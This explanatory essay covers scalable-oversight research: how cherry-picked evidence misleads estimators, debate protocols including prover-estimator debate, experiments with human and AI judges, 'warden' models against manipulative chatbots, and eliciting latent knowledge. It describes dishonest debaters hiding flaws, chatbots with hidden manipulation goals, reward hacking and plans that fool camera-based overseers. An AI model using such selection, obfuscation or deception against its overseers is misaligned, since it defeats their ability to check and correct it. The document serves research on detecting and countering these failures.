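An advocate who wants a high estimate can reveal only the nine digits above 4.5. They add up to 60, and the estimator counts the other eleven as 4.5 each, for a total of 109.5. An advocate who wants a low estimate can reveal only the other eleven, which add up to 18, and the estimate is then 58.5.

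| Digits revealed | Estimate | Range that the digits prove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 to 180 |
| The nine above 4.5 | 109.5 | 60 to 159 |
| The eleven below 4.5 | 58.5 | 18 to 99 |
| All twenty | 78 | 78 |

Every range in the table contains the true sum, because each is calculated assuming only that a hidden digit lies between 0 and 9. An advocate can leave a range uselessly wide but cannot make it wrong. The estimates are narrower, but an advocate can make them wrong by choosing which digits to reveal. The estimator is off by 12 when it has seen no digits and by 31.5 after it has seen nine correct ones.

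### Estimates that never settle

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues ask how far hand-picked arguments can mislead an estimator, and whether enough further arguments will eventually correct the estimate. They consider sums whose terms look random, where the only way to learn about a term is to calculate it.

If the signs behave like coin flips, a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1, has a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100, so it probably lies within 200 of zero. An advocate who reveals only the +1 terms, of which there are about 5,000, raises the estimate to about 5,000, which is 50 standard deviations from the default estimate of zero. Revealing just 300 positive terms, 3% of the total, raises the estimate to 300, which the true sum would exceed by chance only about once in 740 cases. The appendix puts the possible error for n terms at √n times the standard deviation,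 which here would be 10,000. An advocate can reach about half of that, because only about half of the terms have the right sign.

Honest arguments then correct the estimate slowly. Once the advocate has revealed all the positive terms, every remaining term is −1, and revealing each one lowers the estimate by 1. When 7,500 of the 10,000 terms have been revealed, the estimate is still about 2,500.

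An estimate of a finite sum becomes correct once every term has been revealed, but an estimate of an infinite sum may not. Suppose term number x is either +1 or −1 divided by x^(2/3). The variances of the terms add up to about 3.6, so the sum almost certainly converges, and its standard deviation is about 1.9. Yet the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. An advocate who reveals the positive terms among roughly the first 300,000 brings the estimate to 100. Revealing the negative terms among the first 2.4 million would then bring it to −100, and revealing the rest of the positive terms up to about the eight-millionth would return it to 100. Each swing requires more terms than the last, but another swing is always possible, however many arguments have been revealed.

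Even when a quantity provably lies within a fixed range, someone who chooses which terms to reveal can move the estimate from one end of the range to the other. The appendix shows this by clipping the running total of the same series to between −1 and 1. Because there may be no proof that the series converges, the quantity to estimate is the highest level that the clipped totals keep approaching, which always exists. If someone reveals terms that add up to −100, this quantity can differ from −1 only if the remaining terms raise the total by more than 99. That is extremely unlikely, because their sum has a standard deviation of at most 1.9, so the estimate is close to −1. Once someone has revealed enough positive terms to bring the total to 100, the estimate is close to 1. It can keep moving between the two ends for as long as someone keeps supplying terms. The appendix also gives a counterexample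 to letting two advocates with opposite aims take turns.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu think these problems affect only "poorly behaved" quantities. In both infinite examples, the sum is finite only because its infinite positive and negative parts cancel. The researchers suspect that estimates would converge under a condition like absolute integrability, which rules out such cancellation. They could not say how to define such a condition for a heuristic estimator, and were disappointed that a provable bound was not enough.

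Their aim is an estimator that stays close to the conclusion of a good argument even if someone adds any number of misleading ones. For example, once it had the standard argument about the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, nothing short of a major discovery in number theory should move the estimate much. An estimator could achieve this on any finite list of problems by having the expected answers written into it, so they proposed testing candidates on held-out problems. If a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, the aim would be impossible, which they wrote "would call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments."

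Even the twin prime count does not seem fully immune, although it has no cancellation because every pair adds 1. Suppose an advocate lists every twin prime pair up to N and never mentions a number that fails the test. An estimator that treats the remaining numbers as before will count the listed pairs and still expect about as many again among the rest, so its estimate roughly doubles. For N = 2²⁵⁶ the list would need about 5 × 10⁷² entries, which no advocate could write down. So a limit on the length of arguments protects the estimate here, along with the lack of cancellation.

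Elsewhere in the paper, Christiano and colleagues consider a principle that takes length into account. For any true statement φ and any misleading arguments π⁻, there should be a corrective argument π⁺ with

|π⁺| − log G(φ | π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ,

where |π⁺| is the length of π⁺ (and likewise for φ and π⁻), G is the estimated probability that φ is true, and δ is a constant. The logarithm term is large when that probability is low. The principle therefore promises a reasonably short correction that leaves φ looking probable, but allows a longer one when the misleading arguments are longer. In the example with 10,000 terms, undoing 5,000 misleading terms takes about 5,000 more. The researchers doubt that the allowance for |π⁻| fully deals with cherry-picking.

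### Reasoning about whoever chose the arguments

So far the estimator has not accounted for where its arguments came from. Someone who sees the nine high digits and knows that the advocate hides every low one can estimate the sum much more accurately. The eleven hidden digits must lie between 0 and 4, so their expected average is 2, and the best estimate is 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, only 4 above the true sum. If the advocate hides every high digit instead, the expected average of the nine hidden digits is 7, and the best estimate is 18 + 9 × 7 = 81.

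Suppose, though, that the same nine high digits come from someone who picked nine square roots in advance, calculated only those, and reported every result. The best estimate is then 109.5 after all. The digits are the same in both cases but the right estimates differ, so no procedure that takes only the digits as input can be right in both. Christiano and colleagues accept this. They regard a heuristic estimate as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and write that a robust one would also need beliefs about how the arguments were selected. For instance, a reader who knows that an advocate chose the most persuasive argument available should consider that the advocate found nothing stronger.

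Economists study this problem through disclosure games. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Sellers of the best products prove their quality, so buyers infer that the silent sellers have worse products. The best of the silent sellers then gain by disclosing too, and this continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain from disclosure.

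The same reasoning applies to the digits. If the reader counts each hidden digit as 2, the advocate gains by revealing the 3s and 4s. A reader who foresees this will count each remaining hidden digit as 1, the average of 0, 1 and 2, and estimate 81. The advocate then gains by revealing the 2, and a reader who counts each remaining hidden digit as 0.5 estimates 79. Once the advocate reveals the 1s, only zeros stay hidden, and the estimate is exactly 78. If the reader instead counts every hidden digit as 0 from the start, the advocate's best response is to reveal every digit above 0, and the estimate is again 78.

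An advocate who cares only about a high estimate therefore gives the reader everything needed to find the truth. But this works only if the reader knows whether the advocate wants a high or a low estimate. If the advocate wants a low estimate and shows only the low digits, a reader who counts every hidden digit as 0 gets an estimate of 18.

The reader also has to know what evidence the advocate had. Suppose the advocate calculated only the first ten digits and revealed the four high ones, 5, 9, 6 and 8, which add up to 28. A reader who knows this counts the six hidden digits as 2 each and the ten uncalculated ones as 4.5 each, and gets 28 + 12 + 45 = 85. A suspicious reader who wrongly believes that the advocate had all twenty digits counts the other sixteen as 2 each and gets 60. That estimate is off by 18, which is worse than the default estimate.

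The advocate can also keep hiding things if the reader is unsure what the advocate knows. Suppose that, for each digit, there is a 50% chance the advocate never calculated it, and the reader cannot tell which digits those are. A digit may now be missing for innocent reasons, so the reader has to count it as more than the worst possible value. Disclosure stops when the reader counts each missing digit as about 3.6. The advocate then gains by revealing a 4 but not a 3, and so hides every calculated digit from 0 to 3.

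Selection is sometimes detectable. If somebody picked nine digits blindly, all nine would be above 4.5 only once in 512 attempts, so a reader has good reason to be suspicious of the first advocate. But the advocate can easily reduce that suspicion by also revealing both 4s and one of the 3s, which lowers the estimate only from 109.5 to 107. A blind choice of twelve digits would include at least nine above 4.5 about 7% of the time, so this selection looks far less suspicious.

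In a safety review, the developer's aim is usually clear: to release the model. The reviewer can find out what evidence exists by fixing the tests in advance. If the developer must run 1,000 listed tests and submits 600 clean logs, the reviewer can count the other 400 as failures, which gives the developer a reason to submit every clean log. If the reviewer doesn't know how many tests the developer ran, the 600 clean logs could have come from 600 runs or from 60,000. When the advocate is an AI model, its aim is harder to identify, and the reviewer may be running the test to find out what that aim is.

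### Counting what an explanation leaves unexplained

A different remedy evaluates the explanation without asking who chose it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, set it out in Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise accounting starts from a known fact and measures how surprising that fact remains once someone has explained it. The unit is the bit, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin carries one. An explanation also has a price of its own, because it relies on features that could have turned out otherwise. The two amounts are added together:

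total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The wiring looks fairly random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads, so the total is 256 bits.

Somebody might point out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total drops to about 107 bits. The circuit also has two halves, and the NOT gates in one follow a regular pattern relative to those in the other. Adding this pattern lengthens the explanation to 16 bits but raises the predicted chance of TRUE only from 75% to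 78%, so the total hardly changes. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Adding this fact takes another 7 bits and shows that one half is the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

This accounting helps against an advocate who leaves things out, because the missing structure shows up as surprise. Suppose an advocate mentions only the last OR gate, and a reader concludes that the circuit outputs TRUE 75% of the time. Every fact in the explanation is correct, but the reader can tell from the 106 unexplained bits that something important is missing. The accounting also discourages explanations tailored to fit the result, since each free choice in them adds to the total surprise.

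However, an explanation can have a low total surprise and still be incomplete. Hilton could be fairly sure that the 23-bit explanation was the best one, having built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then negating it. When nobody has such knowledge, Hilton suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the result. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, the Alignment Research Center expects to have to do this accounting during training, to cover everything that training might have introduced, including backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger).

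The number of bits assigned to an observation also depends partly on which alternatives we choose to consider. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if we assume the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If the designer could have used a dozen kinds of gate, the same observation would count as more bits, and nothing in the circuit determines which set of alternatives is right.

Surprise accounting requires a fact to explain, and for rare failures the available facts may be too weak to expose an omission. Suppose a model completes a million test runs without a failure. One explanation of how the model works implies a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, and another implies 1 in a billion. The clean record carries about 0.14 bits of surprise under the first explanation and 0.001 under the second. An advocate could therefore omit the one argument that raises the estimated risk a hundredfold,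 and the surprise of the clean record would change by only about 0.14 bits.

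## Whether two opposing debaters cancel each other's selection

A reader who hears from only one advocate has to guess what that advocate left out. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and either can win by pointing out that the other hid an important fact or made a false claim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method as a way to train AI systems.

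An opponent can also make very long arguments checkable. Someone who claims that White can force a win in a board game would have to show an answer to every possible reply by Black, and there may be too many to write down. If an opponent picks Black's replies, the judge only has to follow one line of play. Irving and his co-authors draw an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. With a lone advocate, the judge can only settle questions in NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that the judge can check.

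They also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and with six random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters arguing for different digits chose the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

### The twenty digits with an opponent

Choosing pixels is much like choosing which digits to reveal in the sum of twenty digits, where the true total is 78 and the estimator counts each hidden digit as 4.5. Suppose the advocate for a high estimate now faces an opponent who wants a low one. They get the same number of turns, and each always reveals the digit that helps it most.

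| Rounds completed | Latest pair revealed | Digits still hidden | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 | 90 |
| 2 | 9 and 0 | 16 | 90 |
| 4 | 8 and 0 | 12 | 88 |
| 5 | 6 and 1 | 10 | 86 |
| 7 | 5 and 2 | 6 | 81 |
| 9 | 5 and 3 | 2 | 79 |

The last two digits are both 4s, and revealing them brings the estimate to 78.

With an opponent, the estimate is never off by more than 12 after a full round, whereas a lone advocate could make it wrong by 31.5. But it gets close to the truth only when almost all the digits have been revealed. With half revealed, it is still off by 8, while ten digits picked at random would leave an average error of about 7. The debaters therefore cancel each other's selection here, but the resulting estimate is no better than one from randomly chosen digits.

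A judge who considers the debaters' motives can do much better. In the fifth round, the advocate for a high total reveals a 6 and the opponent reveals a 1. If each debater always reveals the most favorable digit left, every hidden digit lies between 1 and 6. Counting each of the ten hidden digits as the midpoint, 3.5, gives an estimate of 41 + 35 = 76, only 2 below the truth. With a single advocate, this reasoning fails when the reader doesn't know whether the advocate wants a high or low total. In a debate the sides are assigned, so the judge knows what each debater wants, but the judge still has to trust that both debaters know all the digits.

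Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a similar game they call feature debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They measure a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, and argue that even this simple game has some of the problems of real debates, such as debaters confusing the judge or stalling to avoid defeat.

### When one side's arguments are worth more

The digits are a fairly easy case because both sides have strong evidence and will run out of it at about the same time. In an appendix on cherry-picked arguments, Christiano and colleagues construct a sum where one side keeps an advantage forever, even though both sides get equal turns. The xth term is f(x)/xˢ, where f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, and s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. Each term averages zero, and the sum almost certainly converges. With s = 3/4, its standard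 deviation is about 2.3.

Two debaters now take turns revealing the largest terms that favor them. Since one term in three is positive, the advocate's kth argument comes from around position 3k and is worth 2/(3k)ˢ. Two terms in three are negative, so the opponent's kth argument comes from around position 1.5k and is worth 1/(1.5k)ˢ. The ratio of these values is 2¹⁻ˢ, or about 1.19 when s = 3/4. In each exchange, the advocate therefore moves the estimate by about 19% more than the opponent. After n exchanges the estimate is roughly

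((2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ) × (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … + 1/nˢ),

which grows without limit. With s = 3/4 it is about 5 after ten thousand exchanges and 55 after a hundred million, when it is 24 standard deviations from zero.

Every statement in this debate is true and the opponent never makes a mistake, but one side's arguments are worth more per unit of length. After ten thousand exchanges, the advocate has reached about position 30,000 and the opponent only about 15,000, so the judge has seen every positive term between those positions and no negative ones. If the sum stopped at position 30,000, the opponent could catch up once the advocate ran out of terms, but only by revealing all the remaining terms.

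If the opponent could reveal two terms for each of the advocate's, both would reach the same position at the same time, and the estimate would equal the true sum up to that point. But whoever sets the rules would need to know the right ratio. In a debate about a model's safety, nobody knows in advance how many pages it takes to rebut one page of reassurance, and the ratio may change from topic to topic.

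### Flaws that nobody can find

So far, each debater has been able to find its own best evidence, but in many real disputes the hard part is finding the flaw in the other side's argument.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people in front of human judges. Most of the questions came from simple but counterintuitive physics, and many from the book *Thinking Physics*, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Barnes and Christiano found several loopholes and closed them. For example, they added a form of cross-examination because a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and settle on a meaning only after hearing the reply. But a dishonest debater could also often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and found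 no fix for them.

The problem arises in recursive debate, where one side supports its claim with several subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and the two repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. When this works, it saves the judge a lot of effort. A dispute over thousands of lines of code might narrow to which version of a library the company's servers run, which the judge can look up.

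In a standard example of how it fails, x is the product of two enormous primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither can tell which. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest one splits it into ten again. With one bad range at each of five levels, random picks lead to the flaw in only one of every 100,000 debates on average.

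An opponent is supposed to supply whatever the advocate leaves out, but a dishonest debater can prevent this by choosing to break up a false claim in a way that hides the error from both debaters. The judge could side with any debater who insists that there must be an error somewhere, but then a dishonest debater could defeat any long and correct argument by insisting the same thing.

Doubly-efficient debate is meant to avoid the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with modest computing power can then always win, but a programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The main objection, from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that an argument in steps a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

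### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which the honest opponent does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover (Alice), argues for an answer. The other, the estimator (Bob), only assigns a probability to each of the prover's claims, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

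1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability decides whether Alice receives a small starting reward, which she gets if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
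4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out whether they make the original claim true (1) or false (0). Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's payoff is the reverse.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgment replaces the draw.

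Suppose Bob says a claim has a 0.9 probability of being true, then says the two subclaims it requires have only a 0.5 probability of both being true. If Alice said that 0.9 was too high, she gains 0.4 on average for catching the inconsistency. The stakes also rise by a fixed factor ρ at each level, so if an honest Alice loses money while Bob lies consistently, she can more than recover it when he is caught.

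Bob can now defend himself against the argument about primes without factoring anything. Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor. Bob gives her main claim a probability of 0 and gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, with exactly one range containing one. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a person then settles the matter, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is better than Bob does.

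The main theorem turns this into two bounds. It assumes d levels of subclaims and at most q subclaims at a time. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument meets the stability condition described below, she can earn an average of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on nearly every question, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. And for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

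(the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice who always qualifies earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039. An Alice who is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.0023 plus η. Training that maximises her payoff should therefore favor correct answers, as long as η is well below the gap of 0.0016.

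An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the favorable studies, so the conclusion can be certain to fail only if each of them has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion could still be certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

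If an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct. Suppose all 100 steps of Alice's proof are correct. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step fails, giving each step a probability of 99% and the conclusion a probability of 0. Alice knows he is wrong, but he is off by only 0.01 on any step she picks, so she can win very little. Bob's probabilities follow the same pattern as in his honest reply about the primes, and the protocol rejects both arguments because it can't distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors regard this as failing safely, because the bound on a dishonest prover does not need stability. However, some true claims will lose even when both debaters know they are true. Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, and the researchers suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate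 the rest.

The original 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found the error, repaired the proof by redefining stability using the probability of each subclaim on its own, and joined the paper as authors.

The corrected theorem shows that a Bob of moderate size exists, but training may not find him, because the proof constructs him through a procedure that needs the right answers, and obtaining those would take exponential computing power. His size also grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, or eightfold for each extra subclaim. This factor is about 33,000 with five subclaims and about a billion with ten, so gaining stability by citing many separate pieces of evidence requires a much larger Bob. Both bounds are average-case guarantees, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge that they do not prove the judge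 can always tell who is right.

### What happens with real judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The adviser typically argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael et al. found that human judges did better with debate when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Later studies found weaker gains or none when the judge could see everything. This pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from opponents bringing out hidden evidence, as debate's supporters had hoped. Debate helps less when the judge can already see the evidence but has trouble understanding it.

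*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

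The direction of the effect is encouraging, but judges who are right on 57.6% of two-way questions would still be poor supervisors. When the researchers instead asked about a related point after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the difference was not statistically significant. With AI judges and no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

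Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. A strong model proposed answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, a second copy criticized them, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The study scored judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points over a proposer arguing alone, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judges in those pairings also checked answers less often once the critic had spoken, and summarized its objections as if they were testimony. These results suggest that a critic adds little when it knows no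 more than the judge, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave almost all the benefit. But Elasky and his co-authors let the critic agree with the proposer, so that no model had to defend an answer it believed was wrong. Their results therefore provide little evidence about an opponent who is trying to mislead.

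Training puts more pressure on the judge, because debaters learn which arguments win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, the first model replies, and an AI judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues describe its results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. An opponent may therefore slow a debater from learning to exploit the judge without preventing it.

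#### Overseers who expect the AI to be right

Human judges bring their own expectations to a debate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions, each with two possible answers, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, now an old model, and knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Each person got four questions, and the model's own answers were right on exactly three of them.

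After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than if they had copied its answer. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It also rose when the answer was wrong, but by less.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This made them less deferential but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong. That may be the most important benefit, since oversight exists to catch a usually reliable system's failures, but a supervisor who looked only at average accuracy would miss it. In a second study, people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

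#### Splitting up the judge's work

An opponent's objection does little good if the judge never considers it. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested AI judges that checked work against long lists of criteria. In one task, a judge decided whether attempts to replicate research papers met a set of requirements. When it graded 116 requirements at once, its agreement with human experts was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Splitting the list among several copies of the judge raised this to 0.79, but giving one copy the same total budget did not help.

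The researchers then attacked the judges by selection. They left the work unchanged, had a model write eight reports claiming that every requirement was met, and used the one that most persuaded the judge. For one submission, the share of unmet requirements that the judge accepted rose from 8% to 30%. Splitting the list reduced it to 4%, but the average improvement over four submissions was smaller, at 9 percentage points. In a test on code, choosing the best of eight descriptions raised the share of defective changes that the judge accepted from 12% to 44%. A single honest description had made the judge better at spotting defects, so the damage came from the selection.

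Splitting the list of requirements helps when a judge has skipped some of them. It helps much less when somebody has prepared a persuasive argument for each one, but adding an opponent then makes a large difference. In a legal review task, a one-sided memo raised the acceptance of unmet requirements from 33% to 51%. Splitting the list reduced this to 40%, and adding an opposing advocate for each requirement reduced it to 16%. When the attacker could rewrite the memo over five rounds, it eventually got 55% of the unmet requirements accepted by the split judge, or 39% when there was also an opponent. The opponent also caused the judge to reject between 24% and 31% of the requirements that the work did meet. Having the judge reconcile the two sides reduced these false rejections, but the attacker's total rose to 58%, so the opponent no longer gave any protection.

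#### An adviser on the judge's side

A third party can also help without arguing for the opposite answer. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions with the help of a chatbot. In half the conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker of two candidates or invest in a fund with high fees. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it suspected manipulation. The chatbot achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

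The warden was a weaker model than the adversary, which is promising for supervising highly capable systems. Recognizing that somebody is steering a conversation may be easier than knowing the right answer. The judge in the hidden-digits case similarly learns from how the debaters select evidence. Both approaches share a weakness, since the warden sometimes mistook an honest discussion of trade-offs for manipulation. When the chatbot had no hidden goal, the warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points. The protection also varied between tasks. In the hiring scenario, the adversary's success rate fell by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

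### Steering towards questions that people get wrong

All these forms of debate end with a judgment that someone treats as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the formal analyses define the right answer in terms of human judgments. If people make systematic errors, a debater can win by steering the argument towards a question that they misjudge.

A low rate of human error offers little protection when a debater chooses which question the debate ends on. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the simple questions that a debate might end on. A recursive debate with ten subclaims at each of five levels has 100,000 possible final questions, so about 1,000 would get a wrong verdict. A random path would reach one of these in about one debate in a hundred. A debater who controls the path and can predict human mistakes could aim for one every time. In prover-estimator debate,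 Alice, the prover, chooses the path, and the human verdict decides the final payoff. Bob, the estimator, does best by predicting the human's mistake, so he no longer has an incentive to oppose the error.

Irving (2025) replied to this worry on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He models people as a function H that returns a partly random answer to a question, and the debate's overall structure as a procedure M that consults H. A developer then has to justify the assumption that M is safe when it relies on H, but not that H is always right. M has to be designed to withstand both random and systematic human error.

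Random errors are easier to withstand than shared ones. If each person independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a question, a majority of 25 people will be wrong only about 0.04% of the time. But if a common misconception gives each person an 80% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 99.96% of the time, and asking more people raises the error rate further. To withstand a shared misconception, M would have to reach its conclusion by several routes that do not all depend on it. If five routes each fail on 1% of questions and fail independently, at least three will fail together on only about one in 100,000 questions. If they all fail on the same questions, the error rate is still 1%, and a dishonest debater would look for those questions.

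In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide on ε, the amount of human error to allow for. Experiments can measure human error on questions with known answers, but developers want to use debate on questions whose answers are unknown. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research itself contains many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A post version of the paper warns that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

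Juries are one attempt to make human errors less alike. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of their methods for human judges. Juries of AI models showed no significant improvement, even with more members. When the members of an AI jury were all alike and discussed the case, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted the right one. Diverse juries showed the opposite pattern.

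## Reading out what a model knows when the questions are chosen to defeat the reading

In a debate, the judge hears only what the debaters choose to say. If a model represents the true answer internally, its overseers could instead try to get it directly, by training the model to report it or by finding it in the model's internal computation. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Two reporters with the same record

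The AI in the diamond example searches through plans and predicts the camera footage each would produce. People rate only the predicted footage, because many plans are too complicated for them to follow, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage looks best. If swapping the diamond for a fake produces better-looking footage than guarding the real one, a thorough search will find the swap.

A reporter should catch this. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues propose adding the reporter to the predictor as a second output, so that it shares the computation used to work out what is happening in the vault. Developers would train it on situations that people fully understand, such as a weak AI's obvious attempts at tampering, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

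To find out how this could fail, they assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The honest reporter, or direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and reports the matching value in the person's net. The human simulator ignores the positions and works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the plan.

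Suppose the search considers a million plans. In 999,890 of them a thief visibly takes the diamond, and both reporters answer that it is gone. Ten plans protect the diamond, and the other hundred lose it but produce footage that looks just as good. The reporters disagree only about those hundred plans, or 0.01% of the total. But if the search keeps only the plans for which the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, 110 remain, and 91% of them have lost the diamond. If it uses the direct translator instead, only the ten good plans remain.

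The 91% figure depends on the assumption that fooling the camera is easier than guarding the diamond. With a hundred good plans and ten deceptive ones, only 9% of the approved plans would be deceptive. As the real task gets harder, fewer plans accomplish it, so a larger share of the approved plans will be deceptive.

### Why more labels do not help

In the exam example, a large enough random sample would eventually include the gibberish and expose the grader's mistake. A random sample of 10,000 plans would include about one of the hundred deceptive ones, but the person labelling it would mark the diamond as safe, so the human simulator's answer would be scored as correct and the direct translator's as wrong.

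If people label only the cases they are sure about and never make a mistake, the translator and the simulator fit the data equally well. Odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the translator before training are still 3 to 1 after a million labels. If people make predictable mistakes on 0.1% of the questions, the translator disagrees with 10 labels out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million, while the simulator disagrees with none. More data of the same kind then strengthens the evidence for the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

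Christiano and his co-authors also consider labels from people who know more than the observer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that copies the observer would get the label wrong. A reporter that checked all hundred flaws would get it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

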